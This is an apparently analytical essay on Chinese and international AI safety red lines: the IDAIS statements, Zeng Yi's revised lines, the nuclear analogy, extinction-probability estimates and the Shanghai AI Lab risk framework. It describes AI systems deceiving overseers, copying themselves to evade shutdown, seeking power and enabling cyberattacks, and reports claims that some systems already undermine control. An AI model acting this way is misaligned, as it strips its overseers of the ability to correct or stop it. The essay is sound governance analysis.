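The Beijing proposal also included a plan for enforcement. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would adopt matching rules, and access to world markets would depend on an international audit of those rules. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Researchers would develop ways to test for each line before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing it. They have since tested models against several of the lines.

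### Venice, Shanghai and London

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how to enforce the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) set out a procedure for the burden of proof, which had taken up one sentence in each of the first two statements. States would set early-warning thresholds, which are in effect yellow lines. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above them would have to submit a "safety case", which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent experts might have to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

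The burden of proof determines what happens when experts disagree about a vague word such as "substantially". If a regulator has to show that a model "substantially" helps weapon-makers, the developer can go on selling it while the experts argue, but if the developer has to show that it doesn't, the model stays off the market in the meantime. Developers may find that proof impossible. A company can demonstrate that a model did not copy itself in ten thousand trials, but it can't run every trial that a determined user might think of. The Venice signatories accepted that tests give only a coarse picture of a model and don't guarantee safety, so they also asked for monitoring after release, with automatic checks that would shut a model down when someone used it outside the conditions its safety case assumed.

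In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case usually includes an estimate of how often a dangerous failure will happen. The Venice signatories asked AI developers for the same, which brought probability back into a set of prohibitions. The probability here is that of one system failing in a defined way, and engineers can collect evidence about that far more easily than about the probability of human extinction.

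Developers may also misreport their results. The signatories wanted methods that would let a state check a developer's claims and eventually those of another state, such as audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips. Dong, of Tsinghua, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong asks whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder, and proposes independent checks that would not expose a model's parameters or trade secrets. Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics, since someone still has to choose where the red lines go.

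By the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories treated deception as a present problem. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control, and gave examples. In the summary that IDAIS published, they called for safety assurance from developers, systems designed to be safe from the start, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. These red lines apply to actions, whereas four of the five Beijing lines apply to abilities. The change is closer to Russell's preference for rules about behaviour, and perhaps also a response to recent developments, since banning an ability is of little use once systems have it.

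The signatories also had closer ties to the Chinese state than before. They included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the state think tank CAICT, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory was one of the hosts. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* calls the result the "Shanghai Consensus" and says it was reached on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, China's largest AI event. At the conference itself, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves could escape control, which is the danger described in the second half of the first Beijing red line.

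The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, turned to the misuse of AI. The full statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year terrorists, criminals and lone individuals with very little capacity of their own would gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly and described loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems as one of the risks further ahead.

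They also wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and that some could carry out attacks that had once taken specialists weeks. These abilities are very close to what the Beijing cyberattack line forbids. The signatories did not say that any system had crossed it, and one could deny that any had because the line is limited by the words "autonomously" and "serious". But they proposed remedies on the assumption that such systems will exist. Governments and developers would agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release. Trusted defenders would get early access, and companies would check the identity of other users. The London measures thus regulate who may use such a system and when, whereas a strict reading of the Beijing line would forbid it altogether.

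The retreat is reasonable because defenders need the same skill to find the weaknesses first. It works less well for open-weight models, because nobody can check the identity of someone who has already downloaded the parameters. For biology, the London signatories proposed removing the most dangerous knowledge from the training data, but admitted this would only slow its spread.

The wording again differs between the languages. The English text describes some damage from cyberattacks as "now likely", while the official Chinese translation describes it as now hard to avoid. The English puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, and the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The statement gives no calculation for either pair of figures. The recommendations match far more closely than the figures do, which is a practical reason for a group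 that has to sign in two languages to agree on rules.

### Zeng Yi's causal chain

Zeng Yi signed the Beijing statement and then criticised it. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, which he wrote with Guan and two other colleagues, calls the five lines "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory explains or justifies them. The four, who work at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, accept that the statement was a first step. Their complaint is fair, because a bare list gives no basis for deciding whether to add a new danger, such as a system that can win over millions of voters at once.

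Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they measure a risk by how much of humanity it affects, how badly it harms those people and how long recovery would take. An existential risk has the maximum value on all three. They then consider only risks that AI itself causes. If a country launches a nuclear strike because it fears a rival's progress in AI, the result might well be existential, but the case falls outside their red lines because the AI was inactive. This restriction makes the problem manageable, but it leaves out the effects of an AI arms race, which red lines for governments might have addressed.

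The paper also contrasts two attitudes to advanced AI. Constructive thinking is based on trust that people and AI can reach a harmonious symbiosis, and it involves teaching AI human values. Preventive thinking starts from distrust and sets limits beforehand. Zeng has worked on both and regards them as complementary. He gives Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as an example of constructive thinking, since they govern how a robot behaves while it is working properly. Red lines have to hold when the robot malfunctions. A robot that has stopped obeying the First Law will not obey a red line either, so the preventive approach needs barriers outside the machine and people to watch them.

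Preventive thinking looks much like the party's bottom-line thinking, since both begin with the worst case and prepare for it. But the paper never mentions bottom-line thinking, and draws on Bostrom, Bengio and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It reports Bostrom's view that existential risks deserve attention despite their low probability, and cites surveys on when AI might match human intelligence. It does not estimate the odds of extinction.

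From this starting point, the paper describes three stages. First, an event inside or outside the system triggers a critical failure. Second, the AI departs from its purpose and begins to do harm. Third, the harm escalates until it threatens human existence. The defence at the first stage is to remove dangerous triggers, at the second to react quickly to the failure, and at the third to gain time by putting obstacles between the failure and the catastrophe.

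One of the paper's examples, in which somebody gains control of all self-driving cars, shows how the stages fit together. The trigger is a malicious command to the whole fleet. The failure comes when the cars obey and start driving into people, and the harm escalates as wrecks block ambulances and chaos spreads from city to city. A filter would reject any command addressed to every car at once. A quick reaction would let operators stop the fleet within seconds. One obstacle would be to run each city's cars on a separate system, so the attacker would have to break into all of them.

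The authors derive their first three lines from these defences.

1. AI must not be able to bypass or mislead effective human oversight. This follows from the need to react quickly, because people cannot stop a failure they don't know about.
2. AI must not empower anyone to take actions that intentionally target masses of people without their consent. This follows from filtering out dangerous commands.
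3. AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or the environment without human authorisation. This puts an obstacle in the way of escalation.
4. AI must not independently research or develop technologies that do not benefit humanity, such as weapons of mass destruction.

They justify the fourth line by the danger of weapons and the wish to delay a "singularity", a runaway growth in AI's abilities, but don't tie it to any stage of the chain. The rule may be sensible, but it was chosen in much the same way as the five lines they set out to improve.

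They acknowledge that the red lines are not fully defined. The first covers "critical decisions", a term they say needs an operational definition. The third leaves grey areas, because an AI could gain undue influence over the public through social media without breaking any internet rules. The fourth needs a list of the technologies that do not benefit people, which would be hard to write because so much research serves both good and bad ends.

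### Testing the mapping

The authors argue that their four lines can accommodate all five from Beijing, but their explanations of the individual lines do not quite match their final mapping.

| Beijing line | Place in the explanations | Place in the final mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Infrastructure rules for copying; research for improvement, in part | Research |
| Power-seeking | Oversight, in part | Oversight; also infrastructure rules, if government structure represents power |
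| Weapons assistance | Research | Research |
| Cyberattacks | Infrastructure rules; mass action, in part | Infrastructure rules |
| Deception | Oversight | Oversight |

Deception fits well in its new place, and the new line is broader than the old one because it covers misleading people about any critical decision. Power-seeking fits less well. The oversight line deals with it by requiring human consent, which the authors themselves say mitigates the problem only partially. Suppose the delivery company's routing system openly asks for one new power after another, gives honest reasons, and gets a manager's approval each time. It has not bypassed or misled anyone. A regulator could still call its accumulated power undue under the Beijing line, but under Zeng's first line the regulator would have to argue that the oversight was no longer "effective", perhaps because the manager had come to depend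 on the system too much to refuse.

So the merged line no longer covers power that an AI system gains with permission. The people who give permission may not be the ones who bear the consequences, as when a company's owners let an AI system dominate a market. But people could enforce the revised line, because an inspector can check whether a system went around its supervisors much more easily than whether its influence was "undue". The simplest fix would be to keep both lines.

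The revision weakens the coverage of replication more, though the paper discusses this less. A model that copies its parameters to a rented server conducts no research and changes no rule of the internet, so it seems to fall outside the third and fourth lines, even though the Beijing statement expressly includes exact copies. The oversight line would cover it only if someone had classed the copying as a critical decision. It is strange to leave this to interpretation, because replication would defeat any order to shut a system down.

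Weapons assistance does not belong under the fourth line, though the error is minor. The fourth line forbids AI to do dangerous research "independently", while the Beijing line is about helping people who ask. An AI directed by a terrorist is not acting independently. The second line would probably cover that case, because it forbids AI to empower people who plan to harm a population.

The main addition in Zeng Yi's revision is the second line, which has no counterpart among the red lines proposed in Beijing. It goes well beyond weapons to cover mass surveillance, mass control and the manipulation of information or populations, whether individuals or "entities" attempt them. The revision allows exceptions where society has approved, either indirectly through democratic processes or through each person's consent.

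This rule is striking because it comes from scientists at a Chinese state academy. They illustrate it with the hijacked cars and with terrorists and don't discuss any government, but a government is an entity, and nothing in the wording exempts one. Whether a state surveillance programme crossed the line would depend on what counts as approval, which they leave for later refinement, so readers in Beijing and Brussels could both endorse the rule and disagree completely about which cameras it bans.

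### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The Beijing signatories began by writing that coordination between scientists and governments helped avert a thermonuclear catastrophe in the depths of the Cold War, and that humanity needs to coordinate again. A year later, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argued against such comparisons in a Chinese-language article whose title means "Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy". They disagreed with Bengio, with Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who proposed arms control for AI, and with the UN secretary-general's call for an AI regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

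Su and Jia first object that AI and nuclear weapons are different kinds of technology. Nuclear weapons came out of secret laboratories, need scarce materials such as uranium, and have a few well-defined uses. AI develops through open research and becomes valuable by spreading into every field, so in this respect it is more like solar power than nuclear power. People compare AI to nuclear weapons because each seems exceptional among the technologies of its day. Su and Jia think this is a poor basis for an analogy, since two things can both be unusual without being alike.

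The risks differ as well. A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is and only has to find out where it is, such as which country has hidden plutonium. With AI, they argue, regulators and developers share a "common ignorance", since nobody can predict what the harms will be or where they will arise. They add that the nuclear powers had clear bottom lines, while competition over AI has no agreed "risk bottom line" (*fengxian dixian*).

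Su and Jia's second objection is to using the Cold War as a model for relations between China and the United States. Unlike the Soviet and American economies, which were largely separate, the Chinese and American economies depend on each other, and many other countries and companies now matter. They fear that the analogy will turn research into a contest that each side must win. It may also remind latecomers of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted them, and encourage them to race ahead before any rules exist. They think American hawks use the comparison deliberately. They want experts to calm the public with less frightening comparisons, such as electricity, the internet or food safety, and to stop concentrating on superintelligence and doomsday.

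The second objection is a weaker answer to the Beijing statement than the first. The signatories drew the opposite lesson from the Cold War, that bitter rivals can cooperate when both might die. That lesson doesn't depend on China and America resembling the superpowers of 1962, and closer economic ties ought to make cooperation easier. Su and Jia also point out that shocks such as the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments to control nuclear risk, and that AI had not had a comparable one. A supporter of red lines would reply that they are meant to get governments to act before such a shock.

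Their argument about diffusion is a stronger objection, because the Beijing plan takes some of its methods from nuclear control, as well as its hopeful opening sentence. Registering large training runs resembles declaring nuclear facilities, and the signatories speak of preventing the "proliferation" of the most dangerous technologies. Such controls can work while only a few organisations have enough chips to train the strongest models, but they fail when somebody publishes the parameters.

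However, "common ignorance" overstates the problem. The Beijing signatories named five harms in advance and within about two years were reporting evidence of deception and of dangerous skill at cyberattacks, so people evidently knew something about what was coming. Zeng's chain is more useful than a list where people really are ignorant, because an operator who cannot foresee what will make a system fail can still install a switch to stop it.

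The London signatories used a different nuclear comparison, recalling that the Chernobyl accident crippled the civilian nuclear industry for decades and warning that an AI disaster could likewise destroy public trust and waste the technology's benefits. They also drew on biology, proposing tiers of oversight modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Su and Jia had suggested biotechnology as one of the better comparisons for AI, so the two sides are closer on this point than one would expect from their arguments about the Cold War.

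## Why Chinese safety scientists seldom estimate the probability of extinction

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the harms AI could do, lists numerical estimates of the danger from eleven people, none of whom works in China. The estimates range from less than 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both signed the Beijing statement, are listed at 20 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent respectively.

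Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen have all warned about advanced AI, but none appears to have published a probability of extinction. The evidence is thin because it is mostly a failure to find such estimates, and people who compile lists of them in English could easily miss a figure from a Chinese lecture. Still, these scientists speak about the subject often, sometimes to foreign audiences used to hearing numbers.

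### What panels and surveys show

On 29 April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders asked a panel of scientists in North America and Beijing whether Hinton's figure was an exaggeration. FindTube's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, a machine transcript, records the Western answers. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%" if companies went ahead without regulation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal put it above 50 per cent if nobody acted.

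Zeng Yi answered the same question without a number. According to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he agreed with the warning and said that nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so. When Sanders asked him to confirm that he feared losing control of the technology, Zeng again pointed to the lack of evidence.

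This is the most direct comparison available, but it is only one exchange. Zeng was speaking in a second language at seven in the morning, and Sanders never asked him for his own figure. Xue Lan was also on the panel, but Sanders asked him about international cooperation, so the lack of a number in his answers means little.

Surveys give a different impression. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of the questions, which asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. When the survey team grouped respondents by where they had studied, the median was 10 per cent for Asia and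 5 per cent for both North America and Europe.

Researchers who had studied in Asia did give probabilities when a questionnaire asked for them, and their median was higher. But they were not more pessimistic overall, as they also gave a median probability of 15 per cent to human-level AI having "extremely good" long-run effects, against 10 per cent among those who had studied in North America.

The finding has to be used cautiously, because Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China. The survey also groups respondents by where they took the relevant degree, so it would count a Beijing graduate who now works in California as Asian, but not a Chinese scientist who took that degree in Boston. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a modest share of respondents change their minds.

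Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the question was framed and reports critics who think such speculation distracts from harms AI already does. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When organisers put an adapted version to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent.

The best Chinese survey, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), did not ask for a probability. It collected 1,032 valid answers between May and July 2021. About 29 per cent of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, and many of the others did not work in science. The researchers shared the questionnaire partly through the messaging app WeChat, so the respondents were not a random sample. The survey defined strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses people in every respect. Of all respondents,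 68.41 per cent said that strong AI posed an existential risk. Among the 63 who held honours from Chinese scientific bodies, the share was 72.13 per cent.

A respondent could say that strong AI poses an existential risk whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 90 per cent. The difference matters because 77.13 per cent of the respondents also said that people should develop strong AI. Perhaps they thought the danger was remote, that people could control it, or that the benefits justified a serious risk. A question about probability would have helped to separate these views.

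Jamestown Foundation's *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI* has a similar limitation. The students ranked AI lowest of the listed existential threats, but the ranking doesn't show whether they thought the threat from AI was negligible or merely less likely than nuclear war.

Chinese scientists make forecasts about AI, but they seldom estimate the odds of extinction. Zeng and Sun asked respondents when strong AI would arrive, and 2050 was the most popular choice. They also asked the honoured scientists which animal's intelligence an autonomous AI might match by 2030. About a fifth chose the fruit fly, and fewer than one in twenty chose humans. Huang Tiejun, who expected human-level AI around 2045, also predicted in 2015 that people would know within ten years whether machines could surpass them, according to Logogram.

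### The reasons scientists give

Chinese experts most often cite uncertainty as their reason for caution. In *Dialogue with Zeng Yi* (2023), an interview with the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, Zeng explained why he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the largest models for six months. He said that people were not fully prepared for the risks and had begun experimenting too early and too aggressively. He doubted that six months would be enough. His argument depends on how ready people are, so it holds whether the chance of disaster is 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

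Xue Lan uses uncertainty to justify acting before the facts are known. In his answers to Sanders, recorded in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he listed uncertainty about AI risks as the first obstacle to international cooperation, because people may not be able to see the dangers ahead. He therefore wants regulators to stop trying to be accurate and comprehensive all the time, and instead to act quickly, accept some gaps in the rules and fix them later. A regulator who works this way has little need for a precise estimate of the probability of extinction.

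Brian Tse of Concordia AI made the fullest case for precaution in a speech at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which Concordia AI later published. He quoted an international scientific report which found that very good and very bad outcomes both seemed possible, even in the near future. Given that uncertainty, the size of the stakes and the chance of exponential progress, he argued for the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious danger can justify protective measures before anyone has proved that the danger is real. He wanted countries to agree on red lines for risks that the world might find intolerable, test models continually for early warning signs, and prepare responses for when a model crosses a threshold.

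These are good reasons to distrust a precise estimate, but they do not rule out a rough one. A person who is very unsure can say "somewhere between 1 and 30 per cent". Hinton and Bengio face the same uncertainty as Zeng and still give estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that nobody has access to an objective probability of doom but argues that experts' subjective estimates help governments set priorities.

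Chinese scientists do make some uncertain forecasts about danger. The London statement that Tsinghua AIR published includes a one-year forecast about cyberattacks, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed it. Cyberattacks are easier to forecast than extinction because researchers can measure how well AI systems break into computers and extend the trend, while there is no series of past extinctions to extend. Uncertainty therefore explains fairly well why a scientist would forecast cyberattacks and refuse to forecast extinction, but it does not explain why more Western than Chinese scientists try to forecast extinction.

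### Russell's argument and the enforcement of rules

Stuart Russell, one of the conveners of the dialogues, gives another reason for preferring prohibitions. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports his remarks at a financial forum in Hong Kong. Russell said general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that it is hard to define what makes such a system safe. But people can list some things they definitely don't want it to do, such as copying itself without permission. A government can then require developers to show, before release, that their systems will not do these things.

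Toy safety is a simpler version of the same problem. Nobody can list everything that would make a toy safe for every child, but a regulator can ban lead paint and parts small enough to choke on without knowing how many children will die from toys this century. The weakness of this approach is that a toy can pass both tests and still have a cord that could strangle a child.

Russell is British and works in California, so the preference for red lines is not confined to China. Because the red lines came out of joint dialogues, it is hard to say who persuaded whom. A scientist can also publish an estimate of the probability of extinction and still support a ban. Tegmark and Zeng both backed a call to halt the development of superintelligence, though only Tegmark gave Sanders an estimate.

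Zeng's remarks on the panel raise a difficulty for Russell's plan. Zeng cited the work of the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of proof, and said that a provably 100 per cent safe AI may be impossible and that scientists should try to maximise safety instead. Gödel's and Turing's results don't settle the matter, because a proof about one particular system could still be possible. But if Zeng is right, the government will have to accept evidence that copying is unlikely, as in the safety cases proposed in Venice, and somebody will have to decide how unlikely is enough.

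Chinese regulators have already made a decision of this kind about chatbots. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, Tse says that before a company can offer a chatbot to the public, the model must answer a set of questions, and the authorities must find at least 96 per cent of the answers acceptable. An early draft of the rules demanded almost perfect reliability, but regulators relaxed the requirement after companies objected that it was technically impossible.

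The 96 per cent rule suggests that officials do not need an absolute prohibition in order to have something to enforce. They can enforce a rate if they can run the test many times. A failure rate of 4 per cent may be tolerable when the failure is an unacceptable sentence, but not when it is helping someone to make a pathogen. Nobody can run a test for extinction even once, so the case for preferring prohibitions to numbers is stronger for estimates of extinction than for numbers in general. Chinese laboratories do build likelihood into some of their safety thresholds.

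### Agreement without shared odds

Countries can forbid an act without agreeing on how likely it is to end in disaster. The best evidence is that Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden publicly agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as noted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, compiled this and other statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so its selection favours that view.

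Nuclear weapons may be an unusually easy case, since neither government gives up much by keeping a human in charge of them. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) doubts that agreement on AI will usually come so easily. Dong argues that no one can convince everybody that the greatest risk is mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination, a superintelligent takeover or something nobody has thought of, so countries define the problem in ways that suit them. In Dong's account, talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes American companies essential partners in controlling them. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

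If Dong is right, governments will disagree about which acts to forbid as well as about the probability of extinction. A country with strong cyber forces may resist a ban on autonomous attacks, and a country whose companies publish open-weight models may resist rules on replication. These conflicts of interest would remain without probability estimates, but asking for estimates would make agreement harder, because each government would have to defend a number as well as a rule.

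### The motives outsiders infer

None of these scientists seems to have explained publicly why they don't estimate the probability of extinction. The remaining explanations are inferences from their circumstances, mostly made by outsiders.

One possible explanation is that prohibitions and worst-case planning fit the party's vocabulary. Tse ended his Seoul speech by saying that if humanity can prevent worst-case risks, "then we can strive for the best case", which a Chinese official would recognize as very close to Xi's formula. However, Tse was addressing ministers from many countries, and the principle he invoked has a long history in European environmental law. The state think tank CAICT also uses likelihoods when it ranks AI risks. Doctrine may explain why red lines are easy to defend in Beijing, but it does not explain why Chinese safety scientists seldom estimate the probability of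 extinction.

Political caution may also be a reason, since a scientist who said that AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone would raise the question of why the state was funding it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judges that Chinese leaders' immediate priority is to promote AI innovation for economic growth, and that motivation to address catastrophic risks may be limited, as it is elsewhere.

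Chinese scientists can discuss extinction publicly, though. Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and Global Times, a party newspaper, published the speech. In February 2026 a commentator from People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, interviewed him about superintelligence, and China Daily printed excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the words "Better slow than sorry". The state may tolerate the warning but object to a percentage, although there is no direct evidence of such a rule.

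A third explanation is that China has less of a culture of trading such estimates. The term p(doom) spread from LessWrong, an American online forum whose members like to attach probabilities to their beliefs. Logogram remarks that some leading Chinese scientists' views read as though they had never faced the competitive pressure of a LessWrong debate. Tse says that Chinese companies and policymakers discuss when human-level AI will arrive much less than people in the West do, and concentrate on useful and profitable applications. He adds that the government's August 2025 national AI plan doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence.

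Other experts' estimates can considerably change the figure a scientist gives. Krueger told Sanders that Hinton's personal estimate is closer to 50 per cent, but that Hinton gives a lower one out of respect for other experts' opinions. A scientist whose colleagues publish no estimates has nothing to adjust towards, and probably fewer people asking for a number.

The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offer some support. A professor from China had raised the idea of an intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI by AI) on the social network Weibo, and said people there thought it was impossible or years away. But this is one person's impression of social media, and the paper calls its international comparisons speculative. Interviewees from Germany and the United Kingdom described similar scepticism and contrasted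 it with the mindset of Silicon Valley, so northern California may be the exception rather than China.

This cultural explanation is the most convincing of the three because it accounts for the difference between countries. It also fits the 2023 survey, in which researchers who had studied in Asia gave numbers when asked. It is less convincing for Zeng, who has signed statements with Western forecasters for years and appeared with two of them on a panel, by video, where they gave their odds. The reason he gave the panel, that there is no scientific evidence of safety, probably explains his case better than any theory about Chinese culture.

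### Expected loss and the worst case

Suppose a government can deal with only one of two risks from AI. Risk A is a wave of automated fraud, which has a 20 per cent chance and would cost $10 billion. Risk B is an AI system that copies itself through the country's data centres and disables them, which would cost $1,000 billion. Experts cannot agree on the chance of B and say only that it lies between 0.01 and 5 per cent.

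The expected loss from A is 20 per cent of $10 billion, or $2 billion. B would cause a loss of $1,000 billion, so its expected loss could be anywhere from $0.1 billion to $50 billion, depending on how likely B is. B comes before A only if its chance is above 0.2 per cent, the point at which its expected loss is also $2 billion.

The government might also consider a safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the chance of B.

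| Chance of B | Expected loss from B | Risk to deal with first | Expected saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | A | $0.05 billion |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | Equal | $1 billion |
| 5% | $50 billion | B | $25 billion |

The safeguard wastes almost all its cost at the bottom of the experts' range and saves twenty-five times its cost at the top. Using a midpoint doesn't help much, because two reasonable midpoints would lead to very different budgets. The ordinary midpoint is about 2.5 per cent, which gives an expected loss of $25 billion. A statistician might prefer the geometric midpoint, which is as many times larger than the bottom of the range as it is smaller than the top. It is about 0.22 per cent and gives an expected loss of $2.2 billion, barely more than the loss from fraud.

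A worst-case rule avoids the problem by comparing only the sizes of the losses. B ranks first at every point in the range, since $1,000 billion is more than $10 billion. The government can therefore start work without waiting for the experts to agree on the odds.

However, the government cannot use the rule to decide how much to spend. The rule favours a safeguard equally whether the probability is 0.01 per cent, which makes the safeguard poor value, or 5 per cent, which makes it excellent value. Chinese scientists' spending proposals have this problem. Yicai's *10% of AI budget should be earmarked for risk* reports that Ya-Qin Zhang suggested AI developers devote 10 per cent of their funds to studying risk, while the Beijing signatories asked for at least a third of research budgets. Either figure may be sensible, but a worst-case rule gives no reason to choose one over the other.

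The rule also fails when there are two ruinous risks. Suppose Risk C is a pandemic that somebody engineers with an AI system's help, and it would cost $1,100 billion. The rule puts C ahead of B because the loss is slightly larger, even if B is a hundred times more likely. If the losses were equal, the rule would not rank them. Extinction makes this problem worse because every route to it ends in the same loss.

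Expected loss also has a weakness when the possible losses are extreme. If the loss from B were a thousand times larger, B would come first even at a chance of 0.01 per cent, so the two methods would agree. But then any imagined disaster can outweigh every ordinary problem if it is large enough, even when the evidence for it is weak. People who calculate expected losses have to decide when a probability is too small or too speculative to count, just as worst-case planners have to decide which scenarios are too far-fetched.

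Defenders of worst-case planning can answer the spending objection with Tse's proposals for testing and response. Instead of setting the whole budget now on a guess, a government can first pay for tests that show whether any model is close to copying itself, and agree in advance on what will happen if one is. Tse suggested that crossing a threshold could trigger compulsory safety research, stronger assurances and human supervision until developers have proved the system safe. In the example, the government might spend $20 million a year on testing and buy the $1 billion safeguard only when a model completes most of the steps.

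They can also point out that one mistake is worse than the other. The government can cut the budget next year if it spends too much on B, but it may not get another chance if it spends too little and the system escapes. This is a strong argument for caution when the odds are unclear. But it doesn't establish how cautious to be, and a country that overspends on every imaginable catastrophe will eventually have too little money for other needs, such as hospitals.

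The reply depends on the tests giving enough warning. If models gain the dangerous ability suddenly, or hide it, the government will find out too late to buy the safeguard, and would have done better to act earlier on a rough estimate. A rough estimate may also be enough to rank the risks. Of the eleven people in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, all except LeCun put the chance of doom between 10 and 99.9 per cent, far above 0.2 per cent. If B were the disaster they had in mind, all ten would rank it ahead of the fraud.

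The defenders offer less guidance on choosing between two ruinous risks. They can recommend measures that help with both, such as emergency plans and a clear chain of command. But a filter for requests about pathogens does nothing to stop a model from copying itself, and a government that can afford to guard against only one of these risks has to judge which is more likely, though it can do so without giving either a percentage.

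## How Chinese laboratories turn red lines into thresholds

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a procedure for determining how close a model has come to a red line, which makes it easier to plan for the worst case. They issued version 2.0 a year later. Developers who follow the framework work out how a model might cross each red line, test whether the model has the abilities needed to do so, and use the results to decide whether to release it. They also have to judge how likely the harm is, which wasn't necessary for agreeing on the red lines.

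### The yellow line of 2024

The framework's early-warning level comes from *Towards AI-45° Law*, a December 2024 paper by Zhou Bowen and three colleagues at the laboratory, including Wang Yingchun, who later explained the government's three bottom lines. The paper plots a model's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis. If the two grow at the same rate, the model moves up a 45-degree line. The red lines, taken from the Beijing statement, lie towards the lower right, where a model is very capable and not very safe. The yellow line warns that a model is getting close to that region.

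On this graph, a powerful model is acceptable as long as its safeguards are equally strong. Most of the Beijing lines are stricter, because they rule out an ability no matter how strong the safeguards are. The graph is also hard to use because neither axis has a unit. An engineer can show that one model solves more problems than another, but not that its safety has improved by the same amount. Zhou and his colleagues acknowledged that scientists would first have to agree on what the risks are and where the thresholds lie. They presented the yellow line as an extension of existing policies such as Anthropic's, so the idea of early-warning thresholds did not originate in China.

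### The six stages

The laboratory's safety researchers list six stages in the framework on AI45Lab's *Publications* page: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

Developers first identify how a model could cause serious harm, then set thresholds. A red line is an outcome they will not accept, and a yellow line is a sign that the outcome is becoming feasible. In the analysis stage, they mostly run tests, which continue after the model's release. In the evaluation stage, they place the model in a green, yellow or red zone, and in the mitigation stage they reduce the risk until what remains is acceptable. Governance covers the people who make these decisions, such as a risk committee and a review board.

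According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), version 2.0 sets specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. The paper is a companion to version 2.0 that adapts each stage to open-weight models.

Developers connect a red line to a test by analysing the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including any supervision. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless employee or the model itself. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible when the model runs without extra safeguards. A model that is harmless in one environment can be dangerous in another. For example, a model that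 writes attack code is much more dangerous when connected to a hospital's computers than when confined to a sealed test network.

### From a biological red line to a decision

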